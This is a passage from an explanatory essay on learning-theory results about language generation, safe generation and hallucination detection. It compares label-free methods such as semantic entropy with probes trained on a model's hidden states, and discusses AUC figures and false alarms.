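This is consistent with the earlier observation that one negative label is enough on this collection. A labelled enumeration guarantees that the label on the missing number will eventually come. But a detector with a limited number of queries has to guess which numbers to ask about, and if all the answers are "yes", the missing number may be one it did not ask about.

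Bai and colleagues show that a learner can identify every countable collection if it may ask one question at every step indefinitely. The learner asks about all possible strings in order, which gives it a labelled enumeration. It then guesses as Gold's learner does, searching one more candidate at each step. When K is "all except 5", the learner has asked about 5 by the fifth step. At the sixth, its search reaches the right candidate, and it never changes its guess again. The adversary cannot delay this by changing the order of the examples.

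A detector can use its questions more directly by asking only about strings in G. If G is the set of odd numbers, it asks about 1, 3 and 5, and the third answer proves that the system hallucinates.

Unlimited questions also help with generation, but only on uncountable collections, since generation is possible on countable ones without questions. For example, they make generation possible on the union of Hanneke and colleagues' two collections, where K contains all but finitely many of either the negative or the positive integers. The generator starts with the negative integers and asks whether each new number is in K before outputting it. Whenever the answer is "no", it switches to the other side and continues from where it had stopped there. It eventually gets past the finitely many numbers missing from K on one side and stays there.

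### Covering K and avoiding forbidden strings

Kalavasis and colleagues found that negative examples also allow exact breadth on every countable collection of languages. The generator first identifies the target language K from the labels and then proposes every string in K that it has not yet seen.

If the labelled examples are random draws, the chance of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples. For the missing-number collection, the generator can propose "all numbers" until it receives a negative label. Suppose 5 is missing and makes up 1% of the labelled examples. After 1,000 examples, the chance that 5 has not appeared is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If nobody ever labels 5, the generator keeps proposing "all numbers".

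Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that human feedback after pre-training is important for models that should be both correct and broad. Their result requires more than the detection theorem does, because the generator must use the list of candidates to infer the labels of strings it has not seen, while the detector only has to run until it receives the label of a false string in G.

Sometimes a generator must also avoid strings that are correct but harmful. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) add a second unknown language, H, which contains the forbidden strings. The adversary enumerates both languages and labels each string by the one it comes from. The generator must output new strings that are in K but not in H, or a special symbol if only finitely many such strings exist. The labels are incomplete, because strings outside both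 languages never appear, and a string shown as part of K may later turn out to be forbidden. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can always identify the safe part of K. They also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, but their proof assumes that the examples rule out all the candidates smaller than K by some finite step, which can fail when there are infinitely many such candidates. A direct example still shows that safe generation can be impossible. Let K be all the integers, and let H be either all the integers or the integers from some i upwards. If the adversary shows only the integers from 0 upwards as forbidden, the generator must eventually output a negative integer. The adversary then shows −1 as forbidden and waits for an integer below −1, and so on. If this never ends, H contains every integer, and the generator has output forbidden strings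 infinitely often. Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H, because the generator can then output strings that are in a candidate contained in K and outside a candidate that contains H.

### Detectors without truth labels

Some practical detectors use no labels. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several answers to the same question from a model and compares them. Karbasi and colleagues explain that the method relies on the idea that correct answers tend to agree, while hallucinated ones vary and contradict each other.

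Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. The detector groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer. If group i contains a share pᵢ of the answers, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of a model's answers, grouped by meaning, is zero when they all agree and grows as they spread over more groups. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a detector could flag them. But if the model had given the same wrong date each time, the entropy would have been zero.

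In the game, a system's answers can agree perfectly and all be false. This happens if K is "all except 5" and the system always outputs 5. Agreement provides information about G but not about K, so the method has to assume that a model's false answers tend to differ from one another. This may hold for many questions on which a model guesses. It is least likely to hold for falsehoods that the training text often repeats.

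### Detectors trained on labelled statements

Other detectors learn from statements that someone has marked as correct or incorrect. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a sentence. Karbasi and colleagues report that this classifier did much better than methods based on the probabilities the model assigns to text. They also cite Niu and colleagues, who improved detection by training language models on carefully labelled examples of hallucination, and Kamoi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models were poor at spotting errors in other models' responses. These studies tested models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

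In the more recent *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) obtained labels without experts. They used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark the fabricated ones. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the hidden states of the model under test. A probe can score each token as the model writes it, without a search or further samples.

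They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fabricated item higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their classifiers reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

Labels on one model's answers also helped train effective probes for other models, which matters because the search is expensive. The probes detected wrong answers in mathematical reasoning too, although the labels covered only names, dates and similar details.

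This is direct evidence that useful labels don't have to come from experts. But if the web repeats a falsehood, the search may mark it as correct, and the probe then learns from a wrong label. An evaluation that uses labels from the same process may not reveal the error.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the names and dates in some text are fabricated, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 10% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 names and dates, it flags 40 fabricated ones and 95 genuine ones, so most of its warnings are wrong even though it finds most of the fabrications. A false alarm does little harm if it triggers another search, but more if it blocks a correct answer.

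### What the measurements say about the theorem

The probes read the hidden states, while semantic entropy compares finished answers, so part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.71 may come from this extra access. The gap therefore doesn't confirm that detectors need negative labels. A fairer test would give two detectors the same hidden states and train one on correct statements only and the other on both correct and incorrect ones. This would measure how much negative labels help on a particular set of statements, but it wouldn't show whether a perfect detector exists without them.

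The theorem's standard is also far stricter than any AUC. A probe that makes one error in a million statements could still fail it, and a detector without labels could reach an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary questions, which need not include the cases where it fails.

Unlike the theorem's detector, a probe also has to generalise, because it is useful for judging statements that nobody has labelled. The theorem's detector only needs the label of a false string that the system can output. A probe's success depends on whether false statements produce similar patterns in the hidden states, which the theorem does not assume. Tests on new subjects and new models can measure how far that similarity extends, but it cannot be predicted from the theorem.
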